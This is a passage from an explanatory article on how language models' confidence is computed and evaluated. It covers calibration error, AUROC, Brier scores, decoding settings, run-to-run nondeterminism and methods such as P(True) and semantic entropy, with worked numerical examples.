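# Confidence in generative models: how it is computed, how it is shown to users, and why a probability is not a decision

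## Probability, confidence, calibration and decision: the basic concepts

A generative model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text, images or other data and produces new material of the same kind. The most widely used are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Others produce pictures or weather forecasts. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A generative model can usually produce many different outputs, some more probable than others, and the user typically receives one of them.

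This single output tends to be a fluent statement that reads like a recommendation. Its wording may be the same whether the model gave it nearly all the probability or only slightly more than the alternative. Anyone who means to act on it therefore has reason to ask how far to trust the probability behind it, and what else they need to know. Much of the vocabulary for these questions predates generative models, and part of it comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) described the checking of forecasts as a controversy already more than fifty years old.

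An imaginary app identifies mushrooms from photographs. A user photographs an orange mushroom, and the app computes a probability of 0.95 that it is a chanterelle, which is edible, and 0.05 that it is a jack-o'-lantern, which is poisonous. The app prints "This is a chanterelle," and the user must decide whether to eat the mushroom.

A confidence is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.95, offered as the probability that an answer is correct. We can get one from a language model's token probabilities or by asking the model how sure it is. The two numbers may differ, because a token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, not whether the answer is correct.

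### Calibration

A confidence of 0.8 ought to correspond to something in the world. The usual requirement is calibration: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

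No finite test can check this exactly, because confidence can take any value in that range and few answers will share precisely the same one. Researchers therefore sort answers into groups of similar confidence, which they call bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

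$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

Here $B$ is the number of bins, $n_b$ the number of answers in bin $b$, and $n$ the number of answers altogether.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers. It has a confidence of 0.9 in 100 of them, and 75 of those are correct. It has a confidence of 0.6 in the other 100, and 55 of those are correct. Then

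$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.75-0.90| + \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.55-0.60| = 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.10.$$

On average, the confidence is ten percentage points away from the accuracy. Both groups are overconfident, the first much more than the second. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis, the share of correct answers on the vertical axis, and a point or bar for each bin. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The 200 answers give two points, (0.9, 0.75) and (0.6, 0.55). Both lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence; points above it would indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers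 each bin holds. A large gap may rest on only a few answers, so many researchers print a histogram of the confidences alongside.

### How the choice of groups affects the result

There is no natural set of bins. Different choices lead to different scores for the same model, as *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) warns. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width and checks the result with bins that each hold the same number of answers. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on text and image classifiers, uses fifteen bins.

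Changing the number of bins can greatly change ECE. In an example adapted from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), half of a model's answers are wrong and have a confidence of 0.49, while the other half are right and have a confidence of 0.51. Two bins separate the halves at 0.5, so each bin has a gap of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, and ECE is 0.49. With three bins, all the answers fall in the middle one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.50, so the opposite errors cancel and ECE is 0. Brom (2026) notes in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that ECE comes out too high when bins contain few answers, because chance alone pulls the observed accuracy away from the confidence.

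Reliability diagrams are unstable in the same way. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got drastically different pictures. Their algorithm instead chooses the bins from the data, merging neighboring forecasts until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast probability rises. Smooth ECE avoids bins by averaging over nearby confidence values, with a width determined by the data. Binned ECE is still very common. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers "estimated" to "expected" for the E, because the published figure always comes from a finite sample.

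### Discrimination

ECE has a more basic weakness that ideal bins would not fix: it can improve while the confidences become less useful. Of the 200 answers in the earlier example, 130 are correct, or 65%. If every answer is given a confidence of 0.65 instead of its original one, there is only one group, its confidence equals its accuracy, and ECE falls from 0.10 to 0. The reliability diagram then has a single point, exactly on the diagonal. With the original confidences, a person with time to check half of the answers would have started with the hundred at 0.6, where 45 were wrong, rather than the hundred at 0.9, where 25 were. With 0.65 on every answer, that person has no reason to check one before another.

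Giving every answer a confidence of 0.65 removes discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as the proportion of pairs, each made of one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The 200 answers form 130 × 70 = 9,100 such pairs. Before the change, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 3,375 pairs and 4,350 are ties, so the AUROC is about 0.61. After the change, every pair is a tie and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

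AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, which ECE does not, but it cannot detect miscalibration. Halving every confidence in the original example, to 0.45 and 0.30, raises ECE to 0.275 but leaves AUROC unchanged because the order of the answers stays the same. Papers on language models therefore tend to report both.

A confidence score can also do well on both ECE and AUROC without helping a user choose between answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated several answers to each of many questions and gave every answer a confidence equal to the share of correct answers to its question. These scores measured only the question's difficulty, so right and wrong answers to the same question received identical confidence, but they still achieved a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83.

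In real language models, too, better calibration can come with worse discrimination. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) tested a method that derives confidence in factual claims from a model's probabilities. The method's ECE improved from 0.140 on base models, which have only learned to predict text, to 0.088 on models tuned to follow instructions and prompted in chat format, but its AUROC worsened from 0.736 to 0.652.

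### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

Ideally, a forecaster could not achieve a perfect score by always making the same guess. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

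The best-known example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty. If the true probability of being correct is $q$ and the reported confidence is $c$, the expected penalty is $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$, which equals $(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = q$. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21, while reporting 1 raises it to 0.30.

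Of the original 200 answers, the 100 given a confidence of 0.9 have a squared error of 0.01 for each of the 75 correct answers and 0.81 for each of the 25 wrong ones. The 100 given 0.6 have a squared error of 0.16 for each of the 55 correct answers and 0.36 for each of the 45 wrong ones. The errors add up to 46, so the score is 46/200, or 0.230. If all 200 answers are given 0.65 instead, the 130 correct answers contribute 0.1225 each and the 70 wrong ones 0.4225 each, for a total of 45.5 and a score of 0.2275.

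So the useless version scores slightly better! This is awkward but correct, and a decomposition that Dimitriadis and colleagues advocate explains it:

$$\text{mean score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score of the best constant guess, here 0.2275. Miscalibration is how much the forecaster's score would fall if each confidence were replaced with the accuracy of its group, and discrimination is how much lower that corrected score is than the score of the constant guess. For the original answers, the sum is 0.0125 − 0.0100 + 0.2275 = 0.230. Overconfidence raised the score slightly more than the separation of the two groups lowered it. If every answer had a confidence of 0.65, the first two terms would both be zero.

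| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 (original) | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.2300 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2275 |
| 0.75 and 0.55 (corrected) | 0 | 0.61 | 0.2175 |

The corrected version in the last row scores better than the other two. A Brier score alone therefore cannot show whether a model's problem is calibration or discrimination, which matters because calibration is often much easier to fix. Scores from different papers are also not always comparable. The formula above uses one confidence per answer, whereas Brom sums the squared errors over all the options offered, which doubles the score when there are two options.

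Other strictly proper rules exist, and they can rank the same forecasters differently. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is infinite if that probability was zero. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers: The Triptych* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better (lower) Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 to 0.193, but its logarithmic score was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587. Which rule is right depends on how seriously one takes the error of calling something impossible when it then happens.

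### What calibration implies for a single answer

If the mushroom app is calibrated, about 95 of every 100 photographs with a confidence of 0.95 show the species it names. Calibration does not establish whether a particular photograph is one of the 95 because, as Brom states, it is a property of groups of predictions, not of any single answer.

Calibration also does not show that 0.95 is the right probability for this mushroom. The last two rows of the table are both perfectly calibrated on the same 200 answers, yet an answer from the first group has a confidence of 0.65 in one and 0.75 in the other. Gopalan and Hu observe that one calibrated forecaster may give a 60% chance of rain on a day when another gives 30%. Both can be calibrated because they average over different sets of days.

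The same dependence on groups means that a model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for some subgroups. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated for the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to move the average much. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of a large collection of subgroups. Someone still has to choose the subgroups, and there must be enough data on each. Calibration can also fail when the mix of cases changes, so a published calibration figure describes the model only on the questions used to test it. In *Truth in Contrast*, the method's ECE rose from about 0.1 on a balanced test set to 0.4 at the most lopsided mix.

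### Decisions and abstention

A decision is a choice among actions. Gopalan and Hu define a decision task by the set of available actions and a payoff for each combination of action and outcome. A probability contains neither. Two people who read the same forecast of a 30% chance of rain may reasonably act differently. One might leave her umbrella at home because it is heavy, while the other takes his to protect a manuscript he is carrying. The app's two probabilities for the mushroom don't include payoffs either, so those have to come from elsewhere.

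Calibration helps once the payoffs are known. Gopalan and Hu prove that, in every decision task, a person whose only information is a perfectly calibrated prediction can do no better than to treat it as the true probability and pick the action with the highest expected payoff. Jessica Hullman argues in a post on a Columbia University statistics blog that the decision-maker often has other information in exactly the settings where people want a human in charge. A doctor has usually seen and spoken to the patient, and the model has not. A prediction calibrated on the model's information may therefore not be enough to find the best policy given both the model's information and the doctor's. Hullman adds that doctors must answer for individual decisions, and calibration offers no guarantee about those.

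It is often possible to abstain, which means declining to answer or act because confidence is too low. In the simplest arrangement, software accepts answers with confidence at or above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. With a threshold of 0.8, the software accepts 100 of the original 200 answers, of which 25 are wrong, and a person reviews the other 100, of which 55 were already right. Without a threshold, the software would have accepted all 70 wrong answers. If every answer had a confidence of 0.65, the software would accept either all 200 or none, whatever the threshold.

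## How a generative model assigns probabilities to its outputs

A language model has only its token probabilities, which separate software uses to pick one token after another until the answer is complete. The model therefore does not start with a confidence in an answer, whereas the 200 answers in the previous section each came with one.

### From the context to the token probabilities

The model's input, called its context, consists of the user's question, any instructions from the developer, the earlier conversation and any part of the answer already generated. The next token must come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

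The model converts the context into a vector, a list of numbers that carries the information relevant to the next token. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector, which is fixed after training. To score a token, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, sums the products, and adds a constant specific to that token. The result is the token's logit, a raw score that may be positive or negative.

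*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy customer-support system that represents the context "refund order please" as the vector (1.0, 0.5). The candidate token for looking up the order has the vector (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of 0, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 + 0 = 2.5. The other three candidates, which would escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request, have logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Real models do the same calculation with much longer vectors and far more tokens.

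Logits do not sum to one, so the model passes them through the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the example, the exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to about 19.13. Looking up the order gets a probability of 12.18/19.13, or 0.637, and the others get 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. The probabilities must sum to one even if none of the candidates is good.

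Given the same context and exactly the same arithmetic, the model computes the same probabilities every time. Any randomness comes from the decoder, the software that picks the token. To draw a token at random, the decoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a random number in the interval and picks the token whose segment contains it. In the example, looking up the order covers 0 to 0.637 and escalating the case covers 0.637 to 0.839. If the number is 0.70, the system escalates the case, even though looking up the order was about three times as probable.

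The decoder then adds the chosen token to the context, and the model computes a new set of probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{context}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{context}, \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{t-1})$$

Multiplying token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gives a three-token text a probability of 0.36. Because these products soon become tiny, software usually adds log probabilities instead. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different texts of 20 tokens, whose probabilities sum to one.

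### Rules for picking a token

Most decoders let a developer adjust the probabilities before the draw. The best-known setting is the temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax. If there are only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, the first one has the probability

$$p = \frac{e^{2/T}}{e^{2/T} + e^{0}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2/T}}$$

The same token can have a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 2, 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5. The model and its logits are the same, so the increase reflects no new information about the question. Anyone who uses a token probability as a measure of confidence needs to know the temperature used to compute it. The usual choice is 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

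Two other settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With $k = 2$, the support system could only look up the order (0.759) or escalate the case (0.241). Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, the decoder keeps three tokens, because the top two add up to only 0.839. The number of tokens that top-p keeps therefore varies between steps, from one when a single token's probability reaches $p$ to hundreds when the probability is widely spread.

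Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. It tends to produce repetitive text, and it does not always find the most probable text. Suppose the first token is X with a probability of 0.6 or Y with a probability of 0.4. After X, two continuations each have a probability of 0.5, while after Y, one continuation has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks X and produces a text with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, but the text that begins with Y has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

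All of these rules use only probabilities and ignore the consequences of wrong text. If the mushroom app's 0.95 for a chanterelle were a token probability, top-p with $p = 0.95$ would keep only the chanterelle. It would discard the poisonous jack-o'-lantern as improbable, just as it would if both species were harmless. In the support system, wrongly denying a refund may cost the company far more than asking an unnecessary question, but the decoder would choose between them by the same rule if the costs were reversed.

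### The probability of a wording and the probability of a claim

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it assigns these probabilities to three complete answers:

| Answer | Probability | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | 0.40 | Lyon |
| "Paris" | 0.35 | Paris |
| "It is Paris" | 0.25 | Paris |

The likeliest text says Lyon. The likeliest claim is Paris, with a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. To get the probability of a claim, we have to add up the probabilities of every text that makes it:

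$$P(\text{claim}) = \sum_{\text{texts that make the claim}} P(\text{text} \mid \text{context})$$

The decoder's settings can change which claim users see most often. Suppose the first token determines which of the three answers follows. At a temperature of 1, 60% of users get Paris. That share falls to 54% at 0.5 and to 42% at 0.25, where most users get Lyon. With greedy decoding, every user gets Lyon. Developers often lower the temperature to make output more dependable, but here doing so makes the wrong answer more common.

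Nobody can list all the texts that make a claim, so the sum of their probabilities has to be estimated, for example by sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning, which the next section covers. Some texts are also hard to group. Wagner and Abend (2025) ask in *Express Your Doubts* where "probably heads" belongs when the possible claims about a coin toss are heads and tails. A longer answer may make a dozen claims, some right and others wrong.

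The probabilities a model assigns also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) gives a medical illustration in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing for the patient. One prompt might give these phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, while a reworded prompt with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The likeliest phrase changes, but the combined probability stays at 0.60. Dixon treats 0.60 as the probability that the model writes something that means "urgent," not the probability that the case is urgent. A further calibration step on other cases might change it to, say, 0.51. In experiments with two models, Dixon found that estimates built this way were largely stable across paraphrases of the prompt, though the order of the evidence still affected them.

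#### Length and synonyms

Every additional token multiplies the probability of a text by a number that is at most one. An answer of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total probability of about 0.000035, even if everything in it is true. This makes it difficult to compare answers of different lengths. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 is more probable than a ten-token answer whose tokens have 0.9 each, because $0.9^{10}$ is only 0.35. A common remedy is to average the log probabilities over the tokens, which reverses the ranking here. The long answer's average corresponds to 0.9 per token and the short one's to 0.5. The resulting scores are no longer probabilities, and they need not sum to one over the possible answers.

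Synonyms cause a different distortion. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a multiple-choice question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may give much of its probability to "bathtub," a good answer that is not on the list. This leaves little for "whirlpool bath," so "puddle" can score higher. The paper also reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the other option is written "U.S. of A."

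Their correction divides the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is." A rare wording is improbable in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on three tests when the highest-scoring option is taken as its answer.

| Test | Probability of the text | Average over tokens | Holtzman and colleagues' correction |
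|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The model is the same in every column, but its accuracy on OpenBookQA varies by 25 percentage points depending on how the researchers turn token probabilities into a choice. No method is best on all three tests.

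Researchers can sometimes rule out synonyms as the cause of an error. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that synonyms cannot change the winner if the total probability of all unlisted texts is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If "Lyon" leads "Paris" by 0.05 and the unlisted "It is Paris" has a probability of 0.25, counting that text as "Paris" would change the winner. Researchers can also push a model to put more of its probability on the listed options, but the same paper reports that this doesn't always improve accuracy.

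### Likely text and true statements

Even a perfect sum over wordings would give the probability that the model makes a claim, not that the claim is true. A language model first learns from text that people wrote, and people don't mention things in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased toward describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Similarly, if 10% of a population believes the Earth is flat, a model that reproduced that population's spread of opinion would tell roughly one user in ten that the Earth is flat.

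Wagner and Abend distinguish three easily confused probabilities. A coin that lands on heads 60% of the time shows how they differ.

- **Completion:** The probability that a text about the toss continues with "heads" depends on how people write about coins. It could be 0.8 if writers have a habit of choosing heads.
- **Response:** A model that has to predict the toss should always answer "heads," with a probability of 1. It is then right 60% of the time. If it answered "heads" in only 60% of cases, it would be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).
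- **Event:** The probability that the coin lands on heads is 0.6.

Developers tune chatbots to give good responses, so on this account we should expect a chatbot's token probabilities to be higher than its chance of being right. Wagner and Abend conclude that much of what researchers describe as poor calibration is a category error, because token probabilities were never supposed to match the chance of being right. They recommend asking the model to write out that chance instead.

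Wagner and Abend's argument is about what token probabilities mean, and these probabilities may still be useful for a purpose they weren't meant for. For example, they could have good discrimination even if they were all too high. Wagner and Abend accept that the probabilities models write out are often poorly calibrated, although they think better models could fix this. They also accept that text probabilities would match event probabilities if the training text contained only accurate reports of what happened. The closer the training text on a subject comes to that condition, the more reason there is to take a text predictor's probabilities seriously. This is part of why next-token training can favor calibration, as a later section explains.

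The two kinds of probability come closest when each claim has only one short wording. If a prompt lists Paris as option A and Lyon as option B and asks for a single letter, probability is no longer split between "Paris" and "It is Paris", and both answers are one token long. Some probability still goes to other text, so the probabilities of the options sum to at most one, as Brom notes. Suppose A has 0.54, B has 0.27, two further options have 0.06 and 0.03, and the remaining 0.10 is on text that is not an option. Dividing by 0.90 gives 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03. These numbers would sum to one even if all four options were wrong, and a model tuned to give the best response may still put nearly all the probability on one letter.

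Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning consists of sampled tokens like any other text, and the probability of the final answer is conditional on it. That probability can therefore differ from how often the model gives the same answer across runs. For example, if 60% of sampled chains lead to Paris and 40% to Lyon, and each chain makes its own conclusion almost certain, the token probability of the answer will be close to 1 in every run, although the model names Paris in only 60% of them.

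### Why the same request can give different answers

The answer shown to a user is normally one draw from the model's probabilities. If two people ask the model in the example for the capital of France at a temperature of 1, there is a 48% chance that one is told Paris and the other Lyon (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Neither sees that the other answer was possible. Software agents act on the text they generate, so a different draw can change what they do. Hydari and Iqbal describe a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and customers whose status is "active" or "pending" in another.

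This kind of variation is easy to remove in principle. The decoder's random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm, so starting it from the same value, or seed, reproduces the same draws. Greedy decoding needs no draws. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually decodes greedily at that setting, and one would expect the same answer every time.

A model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports the results of giving Alibaba's model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New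 York" and 8 said "New York City." Queens is part of New York City, so the outputs first differed in wording rather than in fact, but every later token depended on which wording the model had used.

Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it starts with $10^{20}$, subtracts $10^{20}$ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Providers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The logits for one person's question therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one has the higher probability.

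Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in outputs to batch size. It disputes the popular explanation that outputs vary because chips run thousands of calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. When it ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, it got exactly the same result each time, but changing the batch size changed the result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also attributes the problem to requests that share a batch. The strongest evidence is that all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical after the company rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size had no effect.

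Token probabilities can vary from run to run even when the text does not. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on exam questions, in batches of 2 to 16, and compared the token probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. We would expect roughly this pattern from the softmax, because a small change in a token's logit changes its probability by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.99. A confidence taken from token probabilities is therefore least repeatable in the middle of the range, where a small shift is also most likely to move it across a threshold such as 0.8.

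These effects can change the final answer. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeatedly asked small models the same multiple-choice questions and found low consistency, even though each answer was a single letter, so differences in wording could not explain the result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites research by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. It also notes OpenAI's warning to developers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs. Besides rounding, outputs from a commercial service may differ because the provider has updated the model or because a search that feeds the context has returned new pages.

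More exact arithmetic makes a model's outputs more repeatable, but storing the parameters with 32 bits each instead of 16 doubles the memory they need. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) proposes avoiding this by storing them with 16 bits and calculating with 32. Thinking Machines Lab's method is slower than the standard software, taking 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26. Neither method makes the answers more accurate. The model in the example would tell every user that the capital of France is Lyon if it used greedy decoding and perfectly repeatable arithmetic.

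## Ways to measure a model's confidence, and how well each is calibrated

Anyone who wants a confidence score from a language model has to construct one. Some methods reuse the probabilities from the run that produced the answer. Others ask the model a further question, generate more answers, or train a second program on graded answers. These methods can give very different scores for the same answer.

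### Token probabilities

The probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer is the measure of confidence that takes the least computation. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter whose probability the model has already computed, so the method takes no extra computation. It requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

Even when the answer is a single letter, its probability can be used as is or rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options sum to 1. In the previous section, an option had a probability of 0.54, or 0.60 after rescaling, because 0.10 of the probability was on text that was not an option. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured how much the rescaling matters for five open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on five tests, using five versions of the prompt and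 500 questions for each combination. Rescaling changed ECE by 0.149 on average. The largest change was for Mistral-7B classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where rescaling reduced ECE from 0.891 to 0.066. Papers use the same name for both quantities, so a published ECE for token probabilities is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which one it used.

Calibration also varies a lot between models. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question, the ECE of the rescaled probabilities ranged from 0.085 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.497 for Gemma-3-4B.

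Token probabilities become misleading when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning can make the model almost certain to give a particular answer, whether or not it is correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues planned a full comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), but because of this problem they moved a reduced version to an appendix. The problem may also explain a result in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026), where three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters showed their work on mathematics problems and the token probabilities of their answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.68 to 0.75.

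Written reasoning can also distort the measured accuracy that confidence is compared with. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked their models to think step by step on a science test but kept a scoring script that looked for the answer at the start of the text. Average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%. When they searched the same texts for the final answer, accuracy rose to 76%. A calibration figure based on the 14% would have made the models look extremely overconfident because the script had missed most of their correct answers.

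Free-text answers have the problems with length and synonyms described earlier. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) removed the options from MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, so that models had to write their own answers. When models chose from the options, the probability of the chosen letter separated right from wrong answers, especially in more accurate models. When they wrote their own answers, the average log probability of the text was generally a poor guide to correctness, and it did not improve comparably in better models.

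### Asking whether the answer is true

One way around the wording problem is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, followed by "Is the answer correct? (a) Yes (b) No." The confidence is

$$\frac{P(\text{(a)})}{P(\text{(a)}) + P(\text{(b)})}$$

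Suppose the model has answered "It is Paris," which had a probability of only 0.25 in the earlier example. If the model then responds to the second prompt by giving (a) a probability of 0.72 and (b) 0.08, the confidence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.90. The probability of the alternative wording "Paris" no longer affects the result, because the calculation uses only the tokens for (a) and (b). This method, usually called P(True), requires one more short run of the model and, again, access to token probabilities.

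In the 2022 results, estimates became better calibrated as models became more capable. Kapoor and colleagues did not see this when they tested Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on their free-text exam. ECE did not fall as accuracy rose, and AUROC improved only slightly. Different models and question formats may explain some of the disagreement, but free-text questions are closer to how people use chatbots.

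Without token probabilities, a user can still ask the model for its confidence in a second message. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 with 99 trivia questions, after discarding one whose answer was disputed. DeepSeek Flash got 90.9% right, but its average confidence in the second message was only 77.6%. Its ECE was 0.133, compared with 0.029 for the confidence it had given along with the answer. For Sonnet 5, the second message had a worse ECE (0.075 against 0.048) but a slightly better AUROC (0.959 against 0.937). DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Sonnet 5 only eight, so small differences like these could easily be due to chance.

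### Agreement among repeated samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times at a temperature above 0 and see how often the answers agree. This needs no token probabilities, so it works with any chatbot. If six of ten answers name Paris and four name Lyon, the confidence in Paris is 0.6.

The difficulty is deciding which answers agree, since "Paris" and "It is Paris" are different texts. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Three of them had published the idea of grouping answers by meaning a year earlier. The 2024 paper uses it to detect confabulations, which it defines as arbitrary and incorrect output. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread:

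$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It is 0 when one possibility has all the probability, and it grows as the possibilities become more numerous and more equal. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. The three answers about the capital of France had probabilities of 0.40 ("Lyon"), 0.35 ("Paris") and 0.25 ("It is Paris"), so the entropy over wordings is

$$0.367 + 0.367 + 0.347 = 1.08 \text{ nats.}$$

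Grouped by meaning, Lyon has 0.40 and Paris has 0.60. The semantic entropy is

$$0.367 + 0.306 = 0.67 \text{ nats.}$$

The difference of 0.41 nats was uncertainty about how to phrase "Paris," which doesn't matter to the user. The remaining 0.67 nats is close to 0.69, the maximum for two claims, so the model is almost evenly split between them. If Paris had a probability of 0.95, the semantic entropy would be only 0.20 nats.

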